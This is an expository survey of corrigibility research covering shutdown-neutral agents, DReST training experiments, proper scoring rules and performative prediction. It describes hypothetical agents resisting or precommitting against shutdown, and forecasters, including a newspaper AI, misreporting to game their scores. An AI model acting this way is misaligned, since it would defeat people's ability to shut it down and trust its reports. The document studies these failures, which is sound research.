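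If dollars count equally at both lengths, Exploit sums to 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest to 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The same example shows how the proof works. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to a slightly worse version with utilities 0 and 2.8. By the Yardstick, it doesn't mind moving one unit from the long trajectory to the short one, which gives 1 and 1.8. By Neutrality, it prefers that to Exploit, which has 1 and 1. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

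With more than two lengths, the proof also needs a weak form of independence, so that we can adjust two lengths without changing the others. In the paper's January 2026 version, this condition is too strong. It requires that an agent indifferent between two lotteries that match in the probability of each length stays indifferent when we mix both with any third lottery. Suppose we mix Early and Late each half and half with the certainty of ⟨0, shutdown⟩. The mixture with Early averages 1/3 at the short length and 0 at the long one, while the mixture with Late averages 0 and 1. By Neutrality+ the agent prefers the second mixture, but the condition requires it to be indifferent.

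The conditions therefore contradict one another as stated. The proof uses only third lotteries that give each length the same probability as the first two do, or that have no lengths in common with them. Limiting the condition to those cases removes the contradiction, and the proof still works.

### An additive representation

Neutrality+ has the form of an additive conjoint representation. Each length is a factor, and what the agent would get at that length is the level of the factor. Neutrality serves as the independence condition, since an improvement at one length improves the whole lottery whatever happens at the others. The Yardstick matches a step on one factor with a step on another, as a standard sequence does. It also excludes agents for which no gain at one length could make up for a loss at another. Solvability needs no separate assumption, because mixing two lotteries of the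 same length can give any level between them.

The representation is also unique to the same extent. We can multiply all the utility functions by the same positive number, and add a different constant to each, without changing any preference. The agent's preferences therefore determine the size of an improvement at one length relative to an improvement at another. But comparing the utility of a short trajectory with that of a long one is meaningless, because the result depends on the constants. The constants cancel out exactly when both lotteries contain the same lengths, so the formula fails to rank two lotteries in just those cases where the agent has no preference between them.

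An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect the probability of each trajectory length. We can't tell from the agent's choices which probabilities that maximizer would be using. If an extra $1 in a short trajectory counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent could be acting as if short trajectories were half as likely, or as if money mattered half as much in them. Designers can therefore make the agent plan as if early shutdown were unlikely while its actual beliefs remain accurate.

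Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance is small, they will still save for the future, but they won't spend anything on staying alive. By contrast, the agents that Armstrong and Holtman designed act as if they will never shut down, so they may start long projects that they are almost certain not to finish.

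### Cases where an agent might still resist

An agent can block its own shutdown without meaning to. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Allowing shutdown would yield fewer paperclips, so the agent loses none by resisting. It would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. Thornley suggests providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

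The fourth condition from 2015 concerns other agents that the agent might create. If it copies itself, the copies will be neutral too. To make capable agents that aren't neutral, it would probably have to train them, and it would then face the problem of getting them to do what it wants. People could also monitor for such training more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. These are reasons to expect few dangerous successors, but Neutrality doesn't rule them out.

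Evidence about the agent's own abilities raises a more fundamental problem. Suppose that if the agent resists and survives, it will conclude that it is powerful and expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. This option, Resist*, yields 0 paperclips if the agent shuts down early and 10 if it doesn't, while Allow still yields 1 and 3. Neither option is better at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ makes the agent resist, because the sums are 10 for Resist* and 4 for Allow.

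Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much about this. If the agent allows shutdown and keeps running anyway, that is also good news, because it suggests that people will let it pursue its goals. Agents will probably be less certain about people's attitudes than about their own power, so evidence about people's attitudes should usually matter more. Both kinds of evidence matter less as the agent learns more, whereas resisting always uses resources. People can discourage resistance further, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist, or by training in even a weak aversion to it.

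Another reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. In Thornley's example, a feeble attempt yields 0 or 11 paperclips, so a neutral agent prefers it to a serious attempt that yields 0 or 10. The feeble attempt raises the chance of a longer run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This is reassuring if low-effort attempts usually fail. But a capable software agent may have low-effort methods that work, and Neutrality gives it no reason to favour or avoid them.

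### Money pumps and the dispute over coherence

Suppose someone prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. They could swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with something worse than they started with.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Yudkowsky in 2019 used such considerations to argue that capable agents will come to behave like expected utility maximizers. If they are right, an agent trained to have gaps in its preferences might fill them in as it became more capable. Thornley, Adam Bales, Sami Petersen and others have disputed these "coherence" arguments. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes completeness. The case for completeness has to rest on the money pump, which shows only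 that an agent with gaps may lose out if it accepts every trade it doesn't disprefer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments for completeness, including one for preferences defined by behaviour.

Resolute choice blocks the money pump. For example, the customer could decide never to accept anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the mint with chips, they would refuse the plain mint and keep the pistachio. I think this is enough to show that capable agents need not have complete preferences. The agent loses nothing by following such a rule, and engineers can test whether the agent follows it.

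The argument about completeness also matters less for deployed POST-agents than it seems. Thornley points out that Neutrality+ makes an agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries, which are the only options a competent agent should face. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when the agent learns to ignore the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

Independence is a bigger problem, because neutral agents violate it even among same-length lotteries. Thornley's example uses these three:

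- X: an 80 percent chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and a 20 percent chance of ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩.
- Y: a 20 percent chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and an 80 percent chance of ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩.
- Z: ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

We can think of X as allowing shutdown and Y as resisting it. A neutral agent prefers X, because the two tie at the short length and X yields 6 rather than 5 at the long one. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets Z or the choice between X and Y. If it plans to choose X, its long trajectories will average about 1.8. If it plans to choose Y, they will average about 2.8, because a larger share of them will be good. So the agent prefers the plan to resist shutdown before the toss, but prefers to allow shutdown if the toss gives it the choice.

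Soares and colleagues found the same kind of problem in utility indifference, where the agent built an arm to press its button after bad luck. Here, if utilities count equally at both lengths, the agent would give up as much as 0.47 at the first step to bind itself to resisting, for instance by building a robot to resist for it. It might also try to change its own preferences. Thornley expects such commitments to require the agent to give up a lot, and expects it to choose the kind that requires the least. People would probably notice that kind, and it might also be fairly harmless, such as a commitment to shut down after all but the very best news.

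This is a problem for the appeal to resolute choice. An agent that made the best plan before the coin toss and stuck to it would resist shutdown without needing a robot. Engineers would therefore have to train the agent not to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down, without also training it to carry out earlier plans in general.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and several co-authors designed a reward for training agents to satisfy POST, and tested it on simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used it to train neural networks. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row, and on the i-th run it gets this reward for collecting a coin of value c:

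λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it has chosen, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one. The first factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often than the others. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths on all of its first four runs. On the fifth run, the agent earns 0.81 for the best long trajectory and about 1.23 for the best short one.

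The reward gives the agent an incentive to score highly on two measures. NEUTRALITY measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. USEFULNESS is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the length it has chosen.

Cullen and colleagues tested agents in gridworlds they hadn't trained on, each with a button that delays shutdown. With two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, the results were:

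| | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents had higher USEFULNESS in the gridworlds they trained on, but the DReST agents did better in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their training environments too closely.

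A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered a better and a worse result at each of two trajectory lengths. Before training, Qwen gave the longer trajectory a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave it 0.789. After training, both models chose the longer trajectory about half the time on new tasks and almost never chose the worse result at either length.

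The more important test was whether the models had also become neutral, since they had been trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes. In one test prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 percent, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The average score would rise from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral model would refuse because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late.

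Across 500 such prompts, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 percent to about 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to 0 for Llama. The training evidently affected cases it did not cover. But Neutrality requires a probability of 0, and a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still influence shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases.

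Three control tests help to show what the models learned. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at each length, was nearly indifferent when it did not affect the scores, and weakly disfavoured it when it lowered both those scores and the average. This is roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its scores, so it may have learned something closer to an aversion to changing the shutdown time. Thornley worried that this kind of trained aversion would be too narrow or too weak.

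The prompts also stated all the probabilities and scores, which a real agent would have to work out for itself. The method's advantage is that developers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts, so they can reward POST accurately. Thornley hopes that accurate rewards and the condition's simplicity will make POST easier to instil robustly than good values. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

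### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST can make an agent perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose an agent in a gridworld can collect a coin worth 2 in a short trajectory, or press a button for more time and collect one worth 4. An agent with the highest possible NEUTRALITY presses the button half the time, so it averages 3 instead of 4. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the agent would still press the button half the time and average 501. Its USEFULNESS would be perfect in both cases, because that measure compares it only with other agents that run for equally long.

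The loss in coins has no upper limit, but with two possible trajectory lengths it never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent that did well on it would always choose the longer trajectory, violating POST.

One reply is that deployed agents won't choose lengths at random, because they will face same-length lotteries and can still make long-term investments. But the objection also applies to lotteries, as another of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can Work, which makes $1 and carries a 1 percent chance of early shutdown, or Steal, which makes $2 and carries a 99 percent chance. If it keeps running, it makes another $100 either way. Work yields $100 on average and Steal yields $3. A neutral agent steals because stealing yields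 a dollar more at each length, and it would still steal if the later payment were $1 million.

Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. This is a bad argument because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone demands $10 to protect your car and will probably smash the windscreen if you refuse. You should pay, because you prefer having paid with an intact windscreen to having kept the money with a smashed one. A POST-agent doesn't similarly prefer a longer trajectory, so it isn't making the tax-dodger's mistake. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but its users, who bear the loss, may well prefer the longer trajectory.

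Thornley's better reply is that a neutral agent lets people shut it down and retrain it. After the theft, developers could teach the agent to care about the law as well as money. If that reduced the value of stealing at the first step from 2 to 0, the agent would work instead. This reply holds only if people can recover from the first reckless act. The agent also needn't be careless about damage, because shutdown can be defined as only the receipt of a particular signal. A neutral robot would still wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car wouldn't count as a shorter trajectory.

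People can also avoid much of the loss by deciding for themselves how long the agent runs. In Thorstad's gridworld, the agent gets more time only if it presses the button itself. But a user who wants a longer run can leave the agent on, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ will plan for that possibility. The loss remains wherever the agent would have to give something up to keep running, and these are the cases where Neutrality is meant to matter. Thorstad asks whether agents are likely enough to resist shutdown dangerously to justify this loss. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured the loss, but they plan to train agents to satisfy Neutrality and test how well those agents pursue goals when the score doesn't depend on how long they chose to run.

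## Proper scoring rules: a complete characterization of honest forecasts

None of the theorems about corrigibility describes every design that works, but there is such a theorem for one kind of honesty, the honest reporting of probabilities. It identifies every way of paying a forecaster under which she expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes.

### Paying for a forecast

In 1905 W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia. Border quotes an American critic in *Convexity and incentive design* who thought the public wanted forecasts "in unequivocal terms". Probabilities are also harder to grade, because a forecast of 70 percent isn't simply right or wrong.

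A scoring rule S pays a forecaster S(p, w) if she reports the probabilities p and the outcome is w. The rule is proper if, whatever she believes, she expects at least as much from reporting her beliefs as from reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if she expects strictly more. Properness alone is a weak condition, since even a fixed fee satisfies it.

Paying a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened is a linear payment, and it rewards exaggeration. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports r, she expects to be paid 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is 0.58 for an honest report and 0.7 for a report of 1.

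Now suppose her penalty is instead her squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. In general, the expected penalty for reporting r is (r − 0.7)² higher than for reporting 0.7, so 0.7 is the only best report. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this rule in 1950.

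### The theorem and its proof

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The theorem is that a scoring rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function G of the forecast such that

S(p, w) = G(p) + G′(p)·(e_w − p).

Here e_w is the forecast that gives w probability 1, and G′(p) is the slope of G at p (or, if G has a corner there, the slope of any line that touches the graph at p and never rises above it). The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. The only other requirement is that payments are finite, except that a forecaster may lose an infinite amount if an outcome she gave probability 0 occurs.

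John McCarthy stated a version of this characterization without proof in 1956. Hendrickson and Buehler proved it in 1971, the year Savage published his own version. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a more general statement with a one-paragraph proof.

With two outcomes, the proof can be drawn as a graph, with the forecaster's probability q of rain on the horizontal axis and her expected payment on the vertical axis. Any fixed report p pays one amount if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected payment is a straight line in q. If the rule has the stated form, this line is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), the tangent to G at p. A convex curve never goes below its tangents, so no report can pay more than G(q) on average, and the honest report p = q pays exactly that.

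Conversely, any proper rule gives a line for each possible report. At each belief, the honest report's line is the highest. The curve G that follows the highest line at every point is convex, and the line for a report of q touches G at q without crossing it. The line is therefore tangent to G at q, so the rule has the stated form.

A designer can therefore pick any convex curve G and calculate the payments from it. If G(p) = p² − p, the slope is 2p − 1. The forecaster then receives G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) = −(1 − p)² if it rains and G(p) − pG′(p) = −p² if it stays dry, which is Brier's quadratic rule. If G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the slope is ln p − ln(1 − p), and the payments simplify to ln p for rain and ln(1 − p) for dry weather. This is the logarithmic rule, which Good published in 1952.

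A rule that gives a score of 1 if the outcome forecast as more likely happens, and 0 otherwise, comes from a V-shaped curve, the larger of p and 1 − p. The curve is convex but has straight sides, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 1.

Because of convexity, a strictly proper rule also gives the forecaster a reason to seek useful information. Suppose a satellite picture would move her belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Her expected squared error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

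### Which proper rule?

The theorem describes every proper rule but doesn't determine which one to use. Doubling G only doubles the payments, and adding a straight line to G changes them by amounts the forecaster can't affect. But curves that bend in different places give rules that penalize different mistakes.

One way to see this is to imagine tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, on sale at prices between $0 and $1. By reporting p, the forecaster agrees to buy every ticket that costs less than p. Her penalty is the profit she misses compared with someone who knew the weather in advance. She expects to profit only on tickets that cost less than her own probability of rain, so she reports that probability. If the prices are evenly spread, her penalty is half the squared error. If they are concentrated near $0 and $1 in the right way, it is the logarithmic penalty. Mark Schervish proved in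 1989 that, under some technical conditions, every proper rule for two outcomes is equivalent to some spread of prices. The rule is strictly proper if there are tickets in every price range.

To single out one rule, we need another axiom, locality. A rule is local if the payment depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose two people give rain a probability of 0.6, but one divides the remaining 0.4 equally between snow and dry weather and the other gives it all to snow. If it rains, a local rule pays them the same. The quadratic rule pays the first person more, because its payment also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability.

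With three or more outcomes, the only local and strictly proper rule is the logarithmic one, up to a positive multiplier and a shift that may depend on the outcome. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this result to the statistician José Bernardo. For smooth rules, the proof is short. Let h(q) be the score when an outcome with reported probability q occurs. An honest forecaster can't raise her expected score by moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another only if q·h′(q) is the same for both. With a third outcome to absorb the remainder, any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 can appear in the same forecast, so q·h′(q) must be constant and h(q) must have the form a·ln q + b. With two outcomes, the argument only relates q to 1 − q, and every rule is local because each probability determines the other.

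Locality is disputed. Bernardo thought that only the probability a scientist gives to the truth should count, but some atmospheric scientists want to give credit for near misses. Another reasonable axiom is symmetry, which requires that reporting p while believing q lose as much expected score as reporting q while believing p. Savage showed that with two outcomes, this loss must then be proportional to (p − q)², as it is under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule isn't symmetric, so with three or more outcomes no strictly proper rule is both local and symmetric.

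The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. Suppose one forecaster believes that the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 1,000, and another believes it is 0.5 but reports 0.491. Both lose the same expected score under the quadratic rule, but the first loses almost ninety times as much as the second under the logarithmic rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

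### What the theorem assumes

A scoring rule can be used only when someone can check the outcome, because the score depends on it. Many questions people would like to ask an AI system have no answer that anyone can check, so they need other methods.

The forecaster must also have no other stake in her report. Suppose she pays the quadratic penalty, but a client who likes high forecasts gives her 0.1 times whatever she reports. Her best report is then 0.75 instead of 0.7. Under any smooth proper rule, a small distortion raises her expected penalty very little, so even a weak outside interest will lead her to distort her report. Multiplying the penalty by ten would reduce the distortion from 0.05 to 0.005.

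The forecaster must care about her average payment, and not about risk or rank. If we know her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, we can correct for her attitude to risk by setting payments so that their utilities follow a proper rule. Because some seasons are harder to forecast than others, meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this generally makes a proper rule improper, although the incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

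The forecast must not influence the outcome. If it can, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

Finally, she must have definite probabilities. Several impossibility theorems show what happens if she doesn't.

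### Forecasters who are unsure of their probabilities

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a forecaster who believes only that the chance of rain is between, say, 0.5 and 0.7. She prefers one report to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in that range, so her preferences are incomplete. Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for such reports is strictly proper, and that a proper one must give every report the same score.

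Someone with no idea about the weather considers every probability of rain possible, from 0 to 1 inclusive. For her to report this honestly, "no idea" must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not it rains. But then better-informed people can't gain by reporting what they know. They will be willing to report it only if all reports get the same score, except that a report can score lower when something happens that it ruled out completely. The result doesn't affect Thornley's neutral agents, whose preferences have gaps even though their probabilities are definite.

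Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user announces a random procedure for turning a range into a single probability, for example by picking a point between its ends. After receiving the report, the user draws a point, acts on it, and gives the forecaster a share of the result. Honesty is then strictly best if every point has a chance of being drawn and each probability has its own best action. But the proof assumes that the forecaster judges her prospects by the same randomly drawn point. If she always judged them by the middle of her range, 0.6, she would do better to hide her uncertainty and report exactly 0.6, because the user would then always take the best action for that probability.

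Another approach is to ask for a second-order forecast, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. One person may be sure that a coin is fair, while another thinks it equally likely that the coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If the payment depends only on the report and that toss, any given report has the same expected payment for both people. They therefore rank all possible reports in the same way, and no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own second-order forecast.

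In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) tried to prove the stronger result that under either of two conditions on the loss function, a second-order rule can't be even weakly proper. One condition requires the loss to be continuous and to fall exactly when the average probability given to the actual outcome rises. This part of the theorem is false as stated, because with two outcomes, the squared error of the average probability meets the condition and is weakly proper. But this loss depends only on the average, so it gives forecasters no reason to reveal how unsure they are. A developer therefore still can't train a model to report this kind of uncertainty just by scoring it against single outcomes.

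Repeated outcomes help distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands on the same, unknown side. Two tosses both land heads with probability 1/4 if the coin is fair, but 1/2 if it always lands on the same side and each side is equally likely to be that one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses several outcomes for each case to make this kind of distinction. This works for data such as labels from several annotators, but many questions have only one outcome to check.

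### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers already use a proper scoring rule to pretrain language models. The usual loss function for predicting text is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. Yet the resulting models often confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated model of text must make errors about facts it couldn't learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The scoring rule applies to the model's probabilities for all 365 dates, but the reader sees only the date the model writes down. The probabilities could be sensible and that date could still be wrong almost every time.

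Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10 percent sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare two models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so developers should change how those benchmarks score answers.

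A penalty for wrong answers is enough to make abstaining worthwhile. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Its choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below 75 percent. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence and averages the reward over all such thresholds, much as the forecaster bought tickets at all prices. The average is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight, and with equal weights it is a version of the quadratic rule.

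Right-or-wrong rewards have a further flaw in training. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, another has a 0.3 chance, and the model gives the first with probability r. Its expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is the linear payment again, so training pushes r towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such training will produce overconfident models. It also describes a correction that subtracts from the reward the probability with which the model chose its answer. On average, training then changes the model in the same direction as the quadratic rule would, at half the rate.

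### Training models with proper scores

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer and its confidence q. The reward is the usual 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. This gives 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong.

With the quadratic penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the reward for correctness included, an answer that has probability p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average if the model reports p. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has a reason both to answer as well as it can and to be honest about its chances. If the reward for correctness had any less weight, a deliberately wrong answer would sometimes score higher than an honest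 attempt with a small chance of success.

The logarithmic rule doesn't work here at any weight. If the reward adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. More weight on correctness would fix this case, but answers with a small enough chance of being correct would still do worse than deliberate errors. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper rules avoid the problem if correctness has enough weight.

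They tested the quadratic version on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. The eight paragraphs supplied with each question included both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also gives averages for six other datasets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

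| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

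The penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the other tasks, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse, while training with the penalty roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still large, so the model had only partly learned to judge its confidence on unfamiliar questions. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

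Other researchers have varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a quadratic penalty to the probabilities a model gives to different statements of confidence, and proves that the best model always chooses the statement closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

A model can have low calibration error without being honest about its confidence in individual answers. If it was right 62 percent of the time, it could state 62 percent confidence in every answer and have almost no calibration error, even if it could distinguish its guesses from its other answers. Its average squared error would be about 0.235. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training, so most of the improvement could have come from learning how often it was right overall. It did learn something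 about individual answers, since a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent (chance) after right-or-wrong training.

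## Honest reports that change what they report on

In 1956, John McCarthy listed the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption often fails when people act on the forecast, and people usually ask for a forecast because they have to decide what to do.

### When a forecast decides the action

Suppose a principal, who asks an expert for advice, must choose between actions A and B. The expert knows that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. She reports a probability for each, and the principal takes the action with the higher report. Her penalty is the squared error of her forecast for that action. Nobody finds out how the other action would have turned out.

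If she is honest, the principal takes A and her expected penalty is 0.25. If she reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the principal takes B and her expected penalty falls to 0.09. Her forecast for B is exactly right, and nobody can catch her lie about A because the principal never tries A. The principal's chance of success drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so a designer can use it without saying which outcomes are good. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee that he ends up with the best action while also giving the expert a strict reason to be honest about it.

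The proof is short if there are two outcomes and the payment depends only on the forecast for the action taken. Let G(p) be the expert's expected score when the principal takes an action that succeeds with probability p and the expert's forecast for it was honest. G must be strictly convex by the characterization of proper scoring rules. Symmetry requires G(p) = G(1 − p), so G is lowest at 0.5. The expert therefore prefers that the principal take B rather than A, and she can bring this about by understating A's probability of success.

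Experts may also steer people towards actions that others have misjudged. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders revise one another's forecasts for each action. Each trader is paid for how much his revision improves the forecast's score on the action taken, and trades on the other actions are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and he expects to earn 2/9 for his correction.

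### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can also change the probability of the event it is about. Let f(p) be the probability the expert assigns to the event after publishing the forecast p. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if f(p) = p, meaning that p is a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point.

If f isn't continuous, there may be no accurate report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 1/2. If distancing always prevents many cases and nothing else does, their probability is 0 after a forecast above 1/2 and 1 after any other forecast, so no forecast is accurate.

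Even when an honest forecast exists, it may not have the best expected score. Suppose people fill their tanks when they hear that fuel may run short, so the chance of a shortage is f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p. The only honest forecast is 0.2. The expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.5p² − 0.05p + 0.15,

which is lowest at p = 0.05. The expert therefore announces a 5 percent chance of a shortage, although the chance is then about 16 percent. Close to the honest forecast, a small misreport costs her almost nothing in accuracy. But it makes a shortage slightly less likely, and the less likely a shortage is, the easier it is to forecast.

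This lie happens to be good for drivers, but the same incentive can do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but under squared error the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes the chance of a run 0.946, so the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore overstate the chance of a run and very probably cause one.

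Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast that gives every outcome some chance is also the best-scoring one. They also proved that, under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence (the greatest rate at which f changes with p) times the report's distance from 0.5. The fuel example reaches this limit, since the gap between 0.05 and 0.1625 is 0.1125, which equals 0.25 × 0.45. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the best reports were an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

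With two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on the forecast's influence. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G is the convex curve behind the rule. We therefore want a curve whose slope is always small compared with how fast the slope changes. If the slope is e^(25p), the ratio is always 1/25, and an influence of 0.25 produces an error of only 0.01. In the fuel example, the expert would report 21.3 percent when the chance was 20.3 percent.

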